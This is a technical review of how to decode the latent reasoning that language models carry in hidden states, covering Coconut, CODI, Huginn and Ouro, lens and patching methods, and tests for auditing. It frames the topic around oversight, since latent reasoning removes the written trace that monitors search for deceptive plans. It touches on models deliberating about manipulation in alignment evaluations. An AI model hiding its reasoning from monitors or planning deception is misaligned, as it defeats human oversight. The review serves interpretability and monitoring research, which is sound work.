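# What it would take to read the latent reasoning of AI models reliably and at scale

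## What latent reasoning is and what reading it requires

Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that a language model carries forward in its hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the network, without writing it out as text. In chain-of-thought reasoning, by contrast, the model writes its intermediate steps in ordinary language before it answers. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), describes both with one scheme, in which the model takes an input x, produces a trace of steps z₁, …, z_M, and then gives an answer that depends on both. The reasoning is explicit if the trace comes out as text, and implicit, or latent, if it stays inside the model.

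Latent reasoning is appealing largely because it could reduce the expense of writing out reasoning. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) points out that current reasoning models can write thousands of tokens per query. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) argues that most of the tokens in a reasoning chain are there for fluency and contribute little to the reasoning.

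But a person or a second model can search a written chain of thought for warning signs, such as a plan to deceive the user, even though the text is not always a faithful account of what produced the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) calls this text "the primary artifact available for monitoring and oversight", and latent reasoning removes it. Hidden states might partly replace it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) decoded words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" from hidden states during alignment evaluations, even where the model's output did not make such deliberation explicit, but they studied standard models rather than models built to reason latently. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) claims that,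 in a model that is built to reason latently, the latent updates agree with the final output better than written chains do. Even if that is right, people can inspect those updates only with a decoder, a method that turns a hidden state into words, numbers or labels a person can read.

Most of the evidence on such decoders comes from four designs, all studied in small models. Coconut and CODI are training methods that researchers apply to existing models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) covers about the usual range of model sizes for these methods, with GPT-2 (roughly 0.1 billion parameters in its small version), a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, and Ouro, with 1.4 or 2.6 billion, are models that their developers trained from scratch. Whether the findings carry over to much larger systems is an open question.

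### Hidden states and the output layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of fixed length: 2,048 numbers in Ouro, 5,280 in Huginn. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the current vector, combines it with information from earlier positions in the text (the part of the layer that does this is called attention), and adds its result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is a hidden state. Near the bottom of the stack it encodes little more than the current token. At the top, one matrix multiplication turns it into a prediction:

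$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$$

Here h is the final hidden state, "norm" rescales it, and the unembedding matrix W_U has one row per vocabulary entry (49,152 in Ouro, 65,536 in Huginn). The softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. This last stage is called the output layer.

When a model writes text, it picks one token from the probabilities it computes and feeds the token's embedding back in at the next position. Later positions can still reach earlier hidden states through attention, so the text is not a complete record of the computation. But only the chosen tokens are fed back into the first layer, and people can read them.

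### Continuous thoughts: Coconut and CODI

Coconut, the method of Hao and colleagues, cuts out the token. The model reads the question and then a marker that opens the latent mode. Its final hidden state at that marker becomes the next input, in the place where a token embedding would normally go. The whole stack runs again and yields another final hidden state, which becomes the input after that. A second marker closes the latent mode and the model returns to text. Each vector fed back in this way is a continuous thought. Aswal and colleagues write the step that Coconut and CODI share as

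$$h_t = F_\theta\big(E(x),\, e_{1:t}\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

where x is the prompt, E turns its tokens into embeddings, F is the transformer, e₁ to e_t are the vectors fed back so far, and "last" picks out the state at the final position. In Coconut the function g changes nothing. In CODI it is a small two-layer network followed by a normalisation. The number of thoughts is usually fixed in advance, commonly at six. Hao and colleagues also tried a classifier that chose when to stop, and it worked about as well.

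A pretrained model has not been trained to take its own output vectors as input, so it has to learn to use them. Coconut teaches this with a staged curriculum on problems that come with written solutions. For example, a solution might consist of the equations 10÷5=2, 2×2=4 and 6×4=24. The model first learns to write all three. In stage 1, a fixed number c of continuous thoughts replaces the first equation, and the model must still write the second and third. In general, k×c thoughts replace the first k steps in stage k, and the stages continue until no written steps remain. The training loss covers only the text after the thoughts, not the question or the thoughts themselves.

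Hao and colleagues say that the training objective rewards a thought for helping to predict the text that follows, not for compressing the sentence it replaced. Anyone trying to read the thoughts therefore can't assume that the second thought contains the second equation, even if the model solves the problem perfectly.

CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaces the curriculum with self-distillation, in which one model plays both teacher and student. As teacher it learns to write out the full solution. As student it passes through its continuous thoughts and then gives the answer. A further loss term pulls the two together at a single position, the token just before the answer (the colon in "The answer is:"):

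$$L = \alpha L_T + \beta L_S + \gamma D, \qquad D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l}\big|\,\text{sg}[h_l^{(T)}] - h_l^{(S)}\big|$$

L_T and L_S are the prediction errors on the teacher's and the student's text, D is the gap between their hidden states at that one position, and α, β and γ weight the three terms. The sum runs over all M layers, and "sg" (stop gradient) means that D adjusts only the student. The idea is that a written solution shifts the hidden state at the colon, and the student can learn to produce the same shift without writing the solution out. Shen and colleagues drop the last step of each written solution from the training data, because otherwise the teacher could copy the result from that step and its hidden state would carry little of the reasoning.

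On GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems, CODI brought GPT-2 to 43.7% accuracy, compared with 44.1% with written steps, 34.1% for Coconut and 19.1% with no intermediate steps. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, it reached 55.6%, compared with 61.6% with written steps. Like Coconut, CODI trains the model to reach a particular result but gives the thoughts themselves no target to imitate, so the model can get there in different ways.

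### Recurrent depth: Huginn and Ouro

The other family adds computation inside a single position. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, applies the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. Each pass through the block is called a recurrence.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn in three parts. A two-layer prelude P turns the input into a vector e. A four-layer core R then runs r times, and a two-layer coda C produces the output:

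$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \;\; (i = 1,\dots,r), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The state starts as random noise, and the core receives e again on every pass. Geiping and colleagues chose both features because earlier work had shown that they help the process settle on a result that does not depend on the starting state. With r = 32, Huginn's eight physical layers amount to 132 layer applications. During training, r varied at random around a mean of 32, which is why a user can choose it freely afterwards. Gradients flowed back through only the last eight passes. The loss applies only to the coda's output, so nothing in training requires intermediate states to be readable through the output layer.

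Ouro loops everything. In the 2.6-billion-parameter version a stack of 48 layers runs four times, for 192 layer applications; the 1.4-billion version has 24 layers. Zhu and colleagues began training with eight passes and cut them to four after the loss became unstable. They also attached the output layer to the end of every pass, together with a gate that estimates the probability λ_t of stopping at pass t. The training loss weights the prediction error of each pass by the probability of stopping there:

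$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} p(t\mid x)\,\ell^{(t)} - \beta H(p), \qquad p(t\mid x) = \lambda_t\prod_{j<t}(1-\lambda_j)$$

with the remaining probability going to the final pass. The entropy term H keeps the gate from always choosing the deepest option. At inference the model can stop as soon as the cumulative stopping probability crosses a threshold, so different tokens may get different numbers of passes. This per-pass loss has a side effect that is useful for reading: the state at the end of each loop is one that training has made decodable.

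A looped model can still write out its reasoning. Zhu and colleagues also released versions of Ouro fine-tuned on reasoning data that includes written solutions, and these versions run the hidden passes for every token of the written reasoning.

| Design | What repeats | How often | Where the training loss reads a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | The whole model, once per thought | Fixed number, often 6 | Text after the thoughts |
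| CODI | The whole model plus a small network | 6 | Text after the thoughts (one position also matched to the teacher) |
| Huginn | A 4-layer core | Variable, mean 32 in training | Output of the coda |
| Ouro | The whole stack of 24 or 48 layers | Up to 4 | End of every pass |

### Tools for reading a state and for testing the reading

The simplest decoder is the logit lens. It takes an intermediate hidden state and applies the output layer to it as though the remaining layers did not exist:

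$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The logit lens produces a ranked list of words. It can work because each layer adds to a shared vector, so neighbouring layers tend to use similar coordinates. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that it works near the output but often fails in earlier layers, where the representation is not yet in output coordinates. It can also fail on whole model families. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) reports that it did not give plausible predictions on BLOOM or GPT-Neo, and introduces the tuned lens, which trains a separate linear correction for each layer. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens and a related decoder to Huginn and found little sign of structured reasoning, but did not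 rule it out. The model may do little structured reasoning, or the decoders may fail to detect it.

A linear probe is a small classifier, softmax(Ah + b), that a researcher trains to predict a label, such as the result of the first multiplication in a problem, from a hidden state h. It can find information that the output layer would miss. But someone has to choose the labels beforehand, and Bau Lab adds that what a probe finds may not reflect how the model works. A hidden state can contain information that no later computation uses.

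The Jacobian lens tries to correct for the change of coordinates without training a classifier. Suppose one nudges a hidden state at some layer very slightly. Later states shift in response, and for a small enough nudge the shift is linear. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes it: each entry gives how much one number in the later state moves per unit change of one number in the earlier state. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over 1,000 prompts, and over the present and all later positions in each, to keep the effect that a state has in general and discard what is peculiar to one context. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, write it for an arbitrary pair of layers:

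$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_v) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_v h_v))$$

Here v is the layer being read and t is the target layer, whereas in the formula for continuous thoughts t was a position in the text. If J_v is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. In a looped model, Wang and Reid give every application of a layer its own index, so layer 10 in Ouro's second loop and layer 10 in its third are read separately. They found that a single lens aimed at the final state was not enough for looped models, and fitted separate lenses for different loops.

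The approximation has known weaknesses. Yan and colleagues show that the average Jacobian is the best linear map from source to target if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution. Real hidden states are only approximately Gaussian, and real networks are not linear. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the errors from both causes grew with distance from the target layer. Gurnee and colleagues report that output from about the first third of the layers is noisy and mostly uninterpretable. The basic version of the method can also name only concepts that fit in one token.

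All these decoders yield readings, and a reading is so far only a correlation. Activation patching tests whether the state matters, by replacing a hidden state with one from another run. In the version that Aswal and colleagues use, the model first runs on a problem (the clean run), then on a partner problem with a different answer (the corrupted run). In a third run it processes the partner problem again, but the researcher overwrites the hidden state at one layer and position with the one from the clean run. The indirect effect is

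$$\text{IE} = 1 - \frac{\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{patched}}}{\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where KL measures how far the output probabilities lie from those of the clean run, averaged over the tokens of the answer. A value of 1 means the one transplanted state restored the original behaviour completely, 0 means it did nothing, and a negative value means it made matters worse. Lens directions allow a finer edit. Given the unit-length direction d for some word, one can add it to a state (h + αd) or remove it (h − (h·d)d) and watch what happens to the answer.

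Interventions can also mislead. Networks often contain several circuits for the same job, so removing a state may leave the answer unchanged even if that state had contributed to it. A striking pattern may also have nothing to do with latent reasoning. To check for this, researchers can use a matched control, which is a model trained the same way but without the mechanism under study. Aswal and colleagues trained one that kept Coconut's curriculum but replaced the fed-back states with learned placeholder tokens. If the same pattern appears in the control, feedback did not cause it.

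### The requirements, stated as tests

To audit a latent-reasoning model with these tools, one would need seven conditions to hold. Each is something an experiment can refute.

1. The auditor has found the right states. Changing them changes the answer, and changing the states left out does not. This can fail at the outset: Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that on logic puzzles Coconut and CODI almost always give the same answer with no continuous thoughts at all.
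2. The steps have justified boundaries. One thought or one recurrence may hold half a step or two steps, so evidence from the computation has to support each division.
3. The decoder separates hypotheses that coexist. A single state may hold several candidate next steps or answers at once, which is called search-frontier superposition. The test is whether one can remove one candidate and leave the others in place.
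4. Readings survive intervention. If a decoded step says 3 × 10 = 30 and one changes the 3 to a 4, the decoded result should become 40. A step that passes is a verified step.
5. The reading reaches every recurrence. Coverage is the share of the states used in the computation that the decoder can validly read. Wang and Reid count a readout as valid only if it moves the relevant word far from its chance rank, about the middle of the vocabulary, and if its direction also supports a causal intervention.
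6. The cost is affordable, both for fitting the decoder and for running it on every answer that needs checking, including long ones.
7. The results hold on new models, and on later versions of the same model, without the auditor having to know the right answers in advance.

Meeting these conditions on a few chosen problems would show that latent reasoning can sometimes be decoded. To show that a decoder is reliable, we would also need to know how often it fails to report something the model computed and used (a missed reading) and how often it reports content that played no part in the reasoning (a false reading).

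False readings are easy to produce. If a decoder lists the ten most likely words for each of six thoughts, it gives sixty entries, and on arithmetic problems many of them will be small numbers. A search for "3", "10" and "30" among them may well succeed by chance. To account for this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe search for a problem's gold trace (a known correct sequence of steps) and run the same search for five traces of equal length taken at random from other problems. If the random traces turn up about as often as the gold trace, the search is too permissive to be informative.

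Missed readings are harder to count, because researchers have to know what the model actually computed. A gold trace is not quite enough, because it gives one correct route to the answer and the model may have taken another. In that case, failing to find the gold trace is not a decoder error. To count misses properly, researchers need either a model whose internal procedure they already know or interventions thorough enough to show that the reading left out nothing important.

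A decoder's error rates matter most when the auditor is looking for something rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 answers involve deceptive planning, and that a decoder misses 10% of these and falsely flags 1% of the others. It will flag 9 real cases and about 100 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve will be real. An auditor could work with that if the error rates are known and were measured on the kind of reasoning being audited. Error rates from arithmetic problems that a small model solves correctly are weak evidence of how often the same decoder would miss a concealed plan.

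## Finding which hidden states affect the answer

A decoder can return sensible words from a state that contributes little to the answer. Aswal and colleagues applied the logit lens to several GPT-2 models as they worked on arithmetic problems, and counted how often a decoded token matched an intermediate result from the written solution. They found matches at 41.5% of the thought positions in CODI and 62.1% in their matched control, which has learned placeholder tokens where Coconut has fed-back states. Yet the control solved fewer problems than CODI (26.4% against 41.8%), and its accuracy fell by only 5 percentage points when the researchers deleted its placeholders. Even a GPT-2 trained only on written solutions, without thought positions, produced matches at 28.2% of the positions they inserted.

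It makes more sense to change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes before trying to decode them. An auditor who began with the decoder would have focused on the control, whose states mattered less. Researchers have changed the states in several ways, from cutting the reasoning short to altering a few directions inside a single thought, and the results do not always agree. Most of the results come from Coconut and CODI on models of 0.1 to 1 billion parameters. Two studies go up to 8 billion, and none of the experiments below used a recurrent-depth model such as Huginn or Ouro.

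### Stopping the reasoning early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and of the 1-billion-parameter Llama with six thoughts each. At test time, they inserted the marker that closes the latent mode after zero to five thoughts, which forced the model to answer from what it had so far. They compared this answer with the one it gave after all six.

They report two measures of agreement with the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The first match is the smallest number of thoughts at which the model gives its final answer. The stable match is the smallest number from which the answer no longer changes. For example, if a model answers 12, 30, 40, 30, 40, 40 and 40 after zero to six thoughts, its first match is at two thoughts and its stable match is at four.

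Two of the three datasets, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, consist of logic puzzles about invented categories. The model reads rules such as "every bompus is a wumpus" and has to decide whether some individual belongs to a given category, which takes three to six steps. ProsQA generally has more chains of rules that don't lead to the answer. The third dataset, GSM8k-Aug, is a version of GSM8k with about 386,000 training problems, whose solutions are written as short equations.

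On the logic puzzles, the thoughts were almost entirely redundant. Every latent model settled on its final answer within the first 4% of the trace on average, and Coconut on ProsQA did so before the first thought (0.0%). Models that write out their steps needed 47% to 98% of them on the same puzzles. On GSM8k-Aug, the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI needed 69.0% (about four out of six) and 53.6% of their thoughts, while the Llama versions needed 22.5% and 37.7%. The share of thoughts needed varied widely between arithmetic problems, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points.

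Early stopping can show that a model does not need its later thoughts, but it cannot show what happens in them if they run. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that a model might search through the puzzle while it processes the prompt or during a full run of latent reasoning. They still limited their later attempts to extract reasoning traces to GSM8k-Aug, because it makes little sense to interpret thoughts the model can do without.

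### Separating training from extra computation

The redundancy on ProsQA is puzzling at first because the GPT-2 version of Coconut reached 98.0% accuracy in the same experiments, compared with 76.0% for a model that answers immediately and 74.2% for one that writes out its steps. If the thoughts are unnecessary, the advantage must come from something else.

The most obvious explanation is a difference in training. Coconut's curriculum includes worked solutions, which the immediate-answer model is never trained on. The GPT-2 version of Coconut was also trained for 50 passes over the data, compared with 25 for the two baselines. To separate these effects from those of the extra computation, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that can answer in three modes: immediately, after latent thoughts, or after written steps. A control token after the prompt selects the mode, and the training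 loss adds up the errors from all three. The modes share the same weights and training data, so any difference between them must arise at inference.

| Three-mode model | GSM8k-Aug: immediate / latent / written (%) | ProsQA: immediate / latent / written (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4 / 22.1 / 41.3 | 94.2 / 94.2 / 88.2 |
| Coconut, Llama 1B | 29.2 / 30.1 / 59.4 | 99.8 / 99.8 / 98.4 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8 / 33.7 / 37.2 | 79.8 / 80.0 / 72.6 |
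| CODI, Llama 1B | 36.1 / 33.7 / 53.6 | 96.8 / 96.4 / 94.8 |

On ProsQA, the latent mode adds almost nothing. GPT-2's accuracy when answering immediately was 76.0% when it trained only on immediate answers and 94.2% when it also trained with Coconut. This gain accounts for most of Coconut's lead. Practice on reasoning steps seems to have made the model better at answering straight from the prompt.

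The arithmetic results are less consistent. The latent mode is clearly ahead only for CODI on GPT-2, by 5.9 points. Coconut on GPT-2 gains nothing from it, although the early-stopping test showed that an ordinary Coconut model depends on its thoughts for the same problems. One reason may be that learning three modes at once weakens the latent one, which scored 22.1% here, compared with 33.1% for Coconut trained by itself. The comparison between modes may therefore understate what thoughts can contribute. Its results also vary between training runs. Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the design from Cywiński and colleagues, who found that latent mode gained 4.9 points for CODI on Llama, whereas the equivalent model in the table loses 2.4.

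### Removing the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues deleted all the thoughts at test time and measured accuracy. They trained separate models for ProsQA and GSM8k, first from GPT-2 and then from the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Besides Coconut, CODI and the placeholder control, they trained a Coconut variant with a perturbed curriculum. At each training step, this variant had a 30% chance of being trained on a stage other than the current one. It kept Coconut's feedback and changed only the order of training.

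| Accuracy with thoughts → without (%) | ProsQA, GPT-2 | GSM8k, GPT-2 | GSM8k, Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 44.6 → 23.5 |
| Coconut, perturbed curriculum | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 51.7 → 49.4 |
| Placeholder control | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 26.8 → 3.9 |

The contrast between logic and arithmetic agrees with the early-stopping results, but the size of an accuracy drop is hard to interpret. Coconut scores 7.7% on GSM8k without its thoughts, while a GPT-2 that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to answer immediately scores 16.8%. Coconut's training ended on problems that always came with thoughts, so part of its 28-point loss probably comes from unfamiliarity with problems that lack them, rather than from losing computation that the thoughts perform.

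A loss also doesn't show that the fed-back states carry the reasoning. The placeholder control, which feeds nothing back, lost about 23 points on Llama, slightly more than Coconut did. It evidently relies on having extra positions to compute in, and Coconut may partly do the same.

The perturbed variant is the oddest case because its GPT-2 version does better without the thoughts, solving 184 problems only without them and 74 only with them. The mixed curriculum may have preserved the model's ability to write out solutions, so that it uses written steps when it has no thoughts. Its 39.1% without thoughts is close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 trained on written steps, and the corresponding figures for Llama are 49.4% and 53.3%. If so, the experiment compares latent with written reasoning and is weak evidence about whether the thoughts were active.

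These counts also show why accuracy alone is a poor measure of influence. CODI on GPT-2 solved 297 problems only with its thoughts and 72 only without them. Removing the thoughts therefore lowered accuracy by 17 points, but it changed whether the answer was correct on 28% of the problems. The statistical appendix gives accuracy without thoughts as 24.8%, slightly below the figure in the table above.

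### Replacing a state

Replacing a thought's hidden state changes its contents but keeps its position, whereas deleting the thought removes both. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests replacement on SWITCH, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 that reasons mostly in text but can emit a marker to enter a latent mode. In that mode, it runs at least four latent steps with feedback like Coconut's, then emits another marker and returns to text.

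One experiment on MATH-500, a benchmark of harder mathematics problems, compared running the model normally with three interventions: replacing each fed-back state with zeros, replacing it with a random vector of the same length, and skipping the latent steps. The most useful results come from problems on which the model had entered latent mode and answered correctly, so normal accuracy is 100% by definition. Zeroing the states cut accuracy to 33.3%, skipping the latent steps cut it to 81.0%, and using random vectors cut it only to 90.5%.

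Nine out of ten answers survived when the hidden state was replaced with a random vector, which is evidence against Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the answer depends on the specific hidden state. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to the original, so the replacement destroys nearly everything the state could encode except its length. The zeroing result alone would support their conclusion, but zeroing probably does harm for another reason. The model never receives an all-zero input in training, and later positions can pick up the disturbance through attention. Skipping the latent positions did more harm than filling them with random vectors, which suggests that the model benefits from having these positions more or less regardless of what they hold.

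The evidence is weak because Yang and colleagues do not say how many problems are in this subset. The percentages match 7, 17 and 19 correct answers out of 21. If the subset was that small, the difference between skipping and random contents is only two problems.

Another, independent reason to expect little content in these states is that SWITCH wrote well over a thousand tokens of text per problem, which could carry most of the reasoning. When the logit lens was applied to the latent steps, the top token was always the exit marker. Lower-ranked tokens hinted at the problem only at the first step, such as "inverse", "arc" and "angle" on a trigonometry question.

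A large loss after zeroing a hidden state does not establish that the state contains something worth decoding. Showing that requires at least replacing the state with a random vector of the same length, and preferably with a real state from another problem, which the rest of the network can process normally.

When all the intermediate reasoning is latent, the content of the thoughts does seem to matter. Aswal and colleagues split each GPT-2 thought into an average for its step number, an average for its problem, and a remainder specific to that problem at that step. In the models with feedback, deleting the remainder reduced arithmetic accuracy the most, while keeping only the remainder did little harm. Adding moderate random noise did not reduce accuracy. The results were less clear on Llama, where every such edit lowered accuracy somewhat.

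### Whether early thoughts matter more

If some thoughts matter more than others, an auditor could concentrate on those. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied Coconut-style models of up to 8 billion parameters and described the early thoughts as "critical causal hubs". They cut off the sequence after a given number of thoughts and counted how often the answer changed. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7% of answers, and keeping only the first changed 8.7%.

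These figures only weakly support the claim. About nine in ten answers did not depend on the thoughts. Keeping the first thought prevented about a fifth of the changes, which is roughly the share we would expect if the model has five or six thoughts and they all matter equally.

Their other evidence comes from small edits to an early thought that kept its length constant. Rotating it towards a direction that favours the correct answer changed 21.5% of outputs. A single gradient step in the direction that most increases the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1%. Editing an early thought can therefore change the answer more often than removing it does. However, the researchers used the correct answer to choose the edits, and an edit in the most sensitive direction is likely to have an effect even if the model makes little use of that direction on its own. Showing that early thoughts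 are special would also require making the same edits to late ones.

Chang and colleagues also transplanted whole latent sequences from one problem into another. They report that 48.3% of the transplants moved the model toward the donor problem's answer, and they interpret this as a transfer of reasoning plans. But 48.3% is no better than chance if the model is equally likely to move either way without a transfer. The transplants also changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% for transplants of written reasoning. So an auditor of these models has no good reason to read only the first thought.

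### Causal tracing

Deleting a model's thoughts leaves the prompt in place, so the model may work out the answer again from the prompt. Causal tracing, the form of activation patching that Aswal and colleagues use, makes this harder because it inserts states from the original problem while the model is working on a partner problem. They score each patch by its indirect effect, 1 − KL_patched/KL_corrupted.

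Suppose, using invented numbers, that the output on the partner problem has an average divergence of 8 from the original output. Patching the third thought alone lowers the divergence to 7, so the indirect effect is 1 − 7/8, or about 0.13. Patching all six thoughts together lowers it to 2, which gives an effect of 0.75. Patching an irrelevant position might raise it to 9, which gives about −0.13. The effects of single thoughts need not add up to the joint effect, because the model may respond only when several thoughts agree.

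On ProsQA, almost all of the effect on the answer came through the prompt positions. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, patching all of these positions reduced the average divergence from 15.3 to 1.6, an indirect effect of about 0.9. Patching the thoughts did not reduce the divergence in any of the models.

On arithmetic, patching the prompt reduced Coconut's divergence only from 10.2 to 4.9, an effect of about 0.5. For Coconut, CODI and the perturbed variant, patching all the thoughts at once had a larger effect than patching the prompt, even though patching single thoughts had small effects. The perturbed variant's accuracy improves when the thoughts are removed, yet the thoughts strongly steer its answers when they are present.

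With Llama, CODI's thoughts again restored much of the original output, but those of Coconut, the perturbed variant and the placeholder control restored almost nothing on arithmetic. Yet Coconut and the control had each lost more than 20 points when their thoughts were deleted. Both findings can hold if these models need the thought positions to work normally but store most of the information about the particular problem elsewhere. Using deletion alone would have led an auditor to look for that information in the thoughts.

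### Finding the directions that matter inside a thought

A thought in GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, and the model may use only a few of them. Aswal and colleagues looked for these with gradients. For thought t on problem i, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state, which gives the direction of change that affects the loss most:

$$g_{i,t} = \nabla_{h_{i,t}} \mathcal{L}_i$$

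They stacked the gradients for all problems into a matrix and used singular value decomposition to find the smallest set of directions that accounts for 95% of its energy, that is, of the summed squares of its entries. These directions form the columns of a matrix B_t, and the space they span is the gradient subspace. To intervene, they scaled the part of the thought that lies in it:

$$h_{i,t} \leftarrow h_{i,t} + (\alpha - 1)\,B_t B_t^{\top} h_{i,t}$$

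Setting α to 0 deletes that part, setting it to 1 leaves the thought unchanged, and larger values, up to 100 in their experiments, amplify that part. If a thought were the two numbers (3, 4) and the subspace were the first axis, α = 0 would give (0, 4) and α = 10 would give (30, 4). As a control, they repeated everything with the same number of randomly chosen directions.

On GSM8k, deleting the gradient subspace reduced accuracy in every model, while deleting random directions had no effect. For Coconut on GPT-2, this is a fair comparison because both deletions removed similar amounts of a thought. The gradient subspace has about 127 dimensions and contains 37% of a thought's length, and by a simple calculation 127 random directions would contain about 41%. Amplification was less specific, since pushing along random directions changed about as many answers as pushing along gradient directions.

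On ProsQA, deleting the subspace changed little, as expected from the earlier tests. Strongly amplifying it did change answers in Coconut and the placeholder control, significantly more often than amplifying random directions. The subspace has only about 12 dimensions and contains 2.6% of the thought's length, compared with roughly 12% for 12 random directions. Amplifying random directions therefore moved the thought several times farther at the same α, yet changed fewer answers. The exception was the perturbed variant, the only GPT-2 model that lost accuracy on ProsQA without its thoughts. The method failed to find a small set of directions responsible.

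The method does not require the correct answer, which helps auditors. When Aswal and colleagues computed the loss from the model's own predicted token, the interventions gave nearly identical results. But the subspace shows only which directions the output is sensitive to, not what they mean. Since the method is linear, it could also miss influence that depends on several directions in combination.

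### Used, bypassed or something in between

Aswal and colleagues argue that latent thoughts influence the answer to different degrees, depending on the task, the model and the direction within the state. They contrast this with work by Zhang and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues, which treats latent thoughts as either used or bypassed. On that view, ProsQA is a clear case of bypassing, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also attribute the results there to shortcuts.

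Aswal and colleagues argue in part that backup circuits can hide a state's influence when the state is removed. If a model can reach the answer either through its thoughts or straight from the prompt, a researcher who blocked each route in turn would conclude that neither mattered, although the model fails if it loses both. The paper cites earlier findings that language models do contain such duplicate circuits and sometimes repair themselves when one is damaged.

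However, this argument does little to show that the thoughts affect the answer on ProsQA, where "bypassed" seems a reasonable description. Causal tracing is close to the joint test, because the partner problem disrupts the direct route while the patch restores the thoughts. Restoring them still recovered nothing. Patching the output of the attention layers separately has small effects. Amplifying certain directions can also change the answer, but pushing a component to many times its normal size shows what the state could do, which may be quite different from what it does in ordinary use.

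The binary view fails on arithmetic. It can't account for the perturbed variant, whose thoughts influence its answers but on balance make them worse. It also fits poorly with CODI, in which single thoughts have little effect but all six together have a large effect.

An auditor still has to decide which states to leave unread, so a graded measure needs a cut-off. Setting that cut-off by deleting one state at a time is risky, because backup circuits can compensate for the deleted state. But six thoughts can be deleted in 63 different combinations, even before considering layers, directions or positions in the prompt. Experiments so far have mostly tested single thoughts, all of them together, or everything after a given point.

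## Dividing continuous computation into steps

Once an auditor knows which hidden states matter, they still have to decide what counts as one step. In a written solution, each equation is a step that they can check separately. A model that solves a three-equation problem in six continuous thoughts might spend two thoughts on each equation, work on the first two equations together before solving the third, or skip one by using a shortcut. An auditor who assumes the wrong division will look for an equation in the wrong thoughts and may blame the decoder for not finding it.

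The two obvious units in the architecture are the latent position (one continuous thought) and the recurrence. An auditor could instead start a new step wherever the decoded content changes. A stricter definition ends a step only at a state that summarises everything the later computation needs, so that the auditor can study the computation before and after that state separately.

### Whether each thought is a step

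Coconut's curriculum gives some reason to treat thoughts as steps, because a fixed number of thoughts replaces each written equation. The clearest test of the idea uses CODI and comes from Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, who trained a three-layer transformer with six thoughts on a task whose intermediate values are all known. The model receives numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and updates a running value:

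$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate value s₂ is 5, the remainder when 6×9+1 = 55 is divided by 50, and the answer s₃ is 5×4+1 = 21.

On problems with two updates, the logit lens found s₂ at all six thoughts, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. A linear probe found it earlier, at the marker that opens the latent mode. So the model had largely computed s₂ before its first thought, and the six thoughts held copies of it.

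Liang and Pan then tested which copies the model used. They took pairs of problems with the same x₃ but different values of s₂, and replaced one state in the first problem with the corresponding state from the second. This switched the answer to that of the second problem in 90.1% of cases at the opening marker, 80.1% at the first thought, 71.5% at the second, and only 0.5% at the fifth. Late copies could still be useful, however. When they blocked the answer position from reading any of the latent positions except one, the third thought alone preserved 94% of correct answers and the fourth 80%.

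These results are compatible if the copies are redundant. Replacing the fourth thought leaves the old value in the first three, where the answer position can still read it, but replacing the first thought also changes the later thoughts computed from it.

The final input, x₃, instead reaches the answer position more or less directly from the prompt, and the model combines it with s₂ there. When the researchers corrupted x₃, restoring the original states at the thoughts recovered none of the lost accuracy, but restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of it. The model therefore performs the first update largely before the thoughts begin, and the second after they end.

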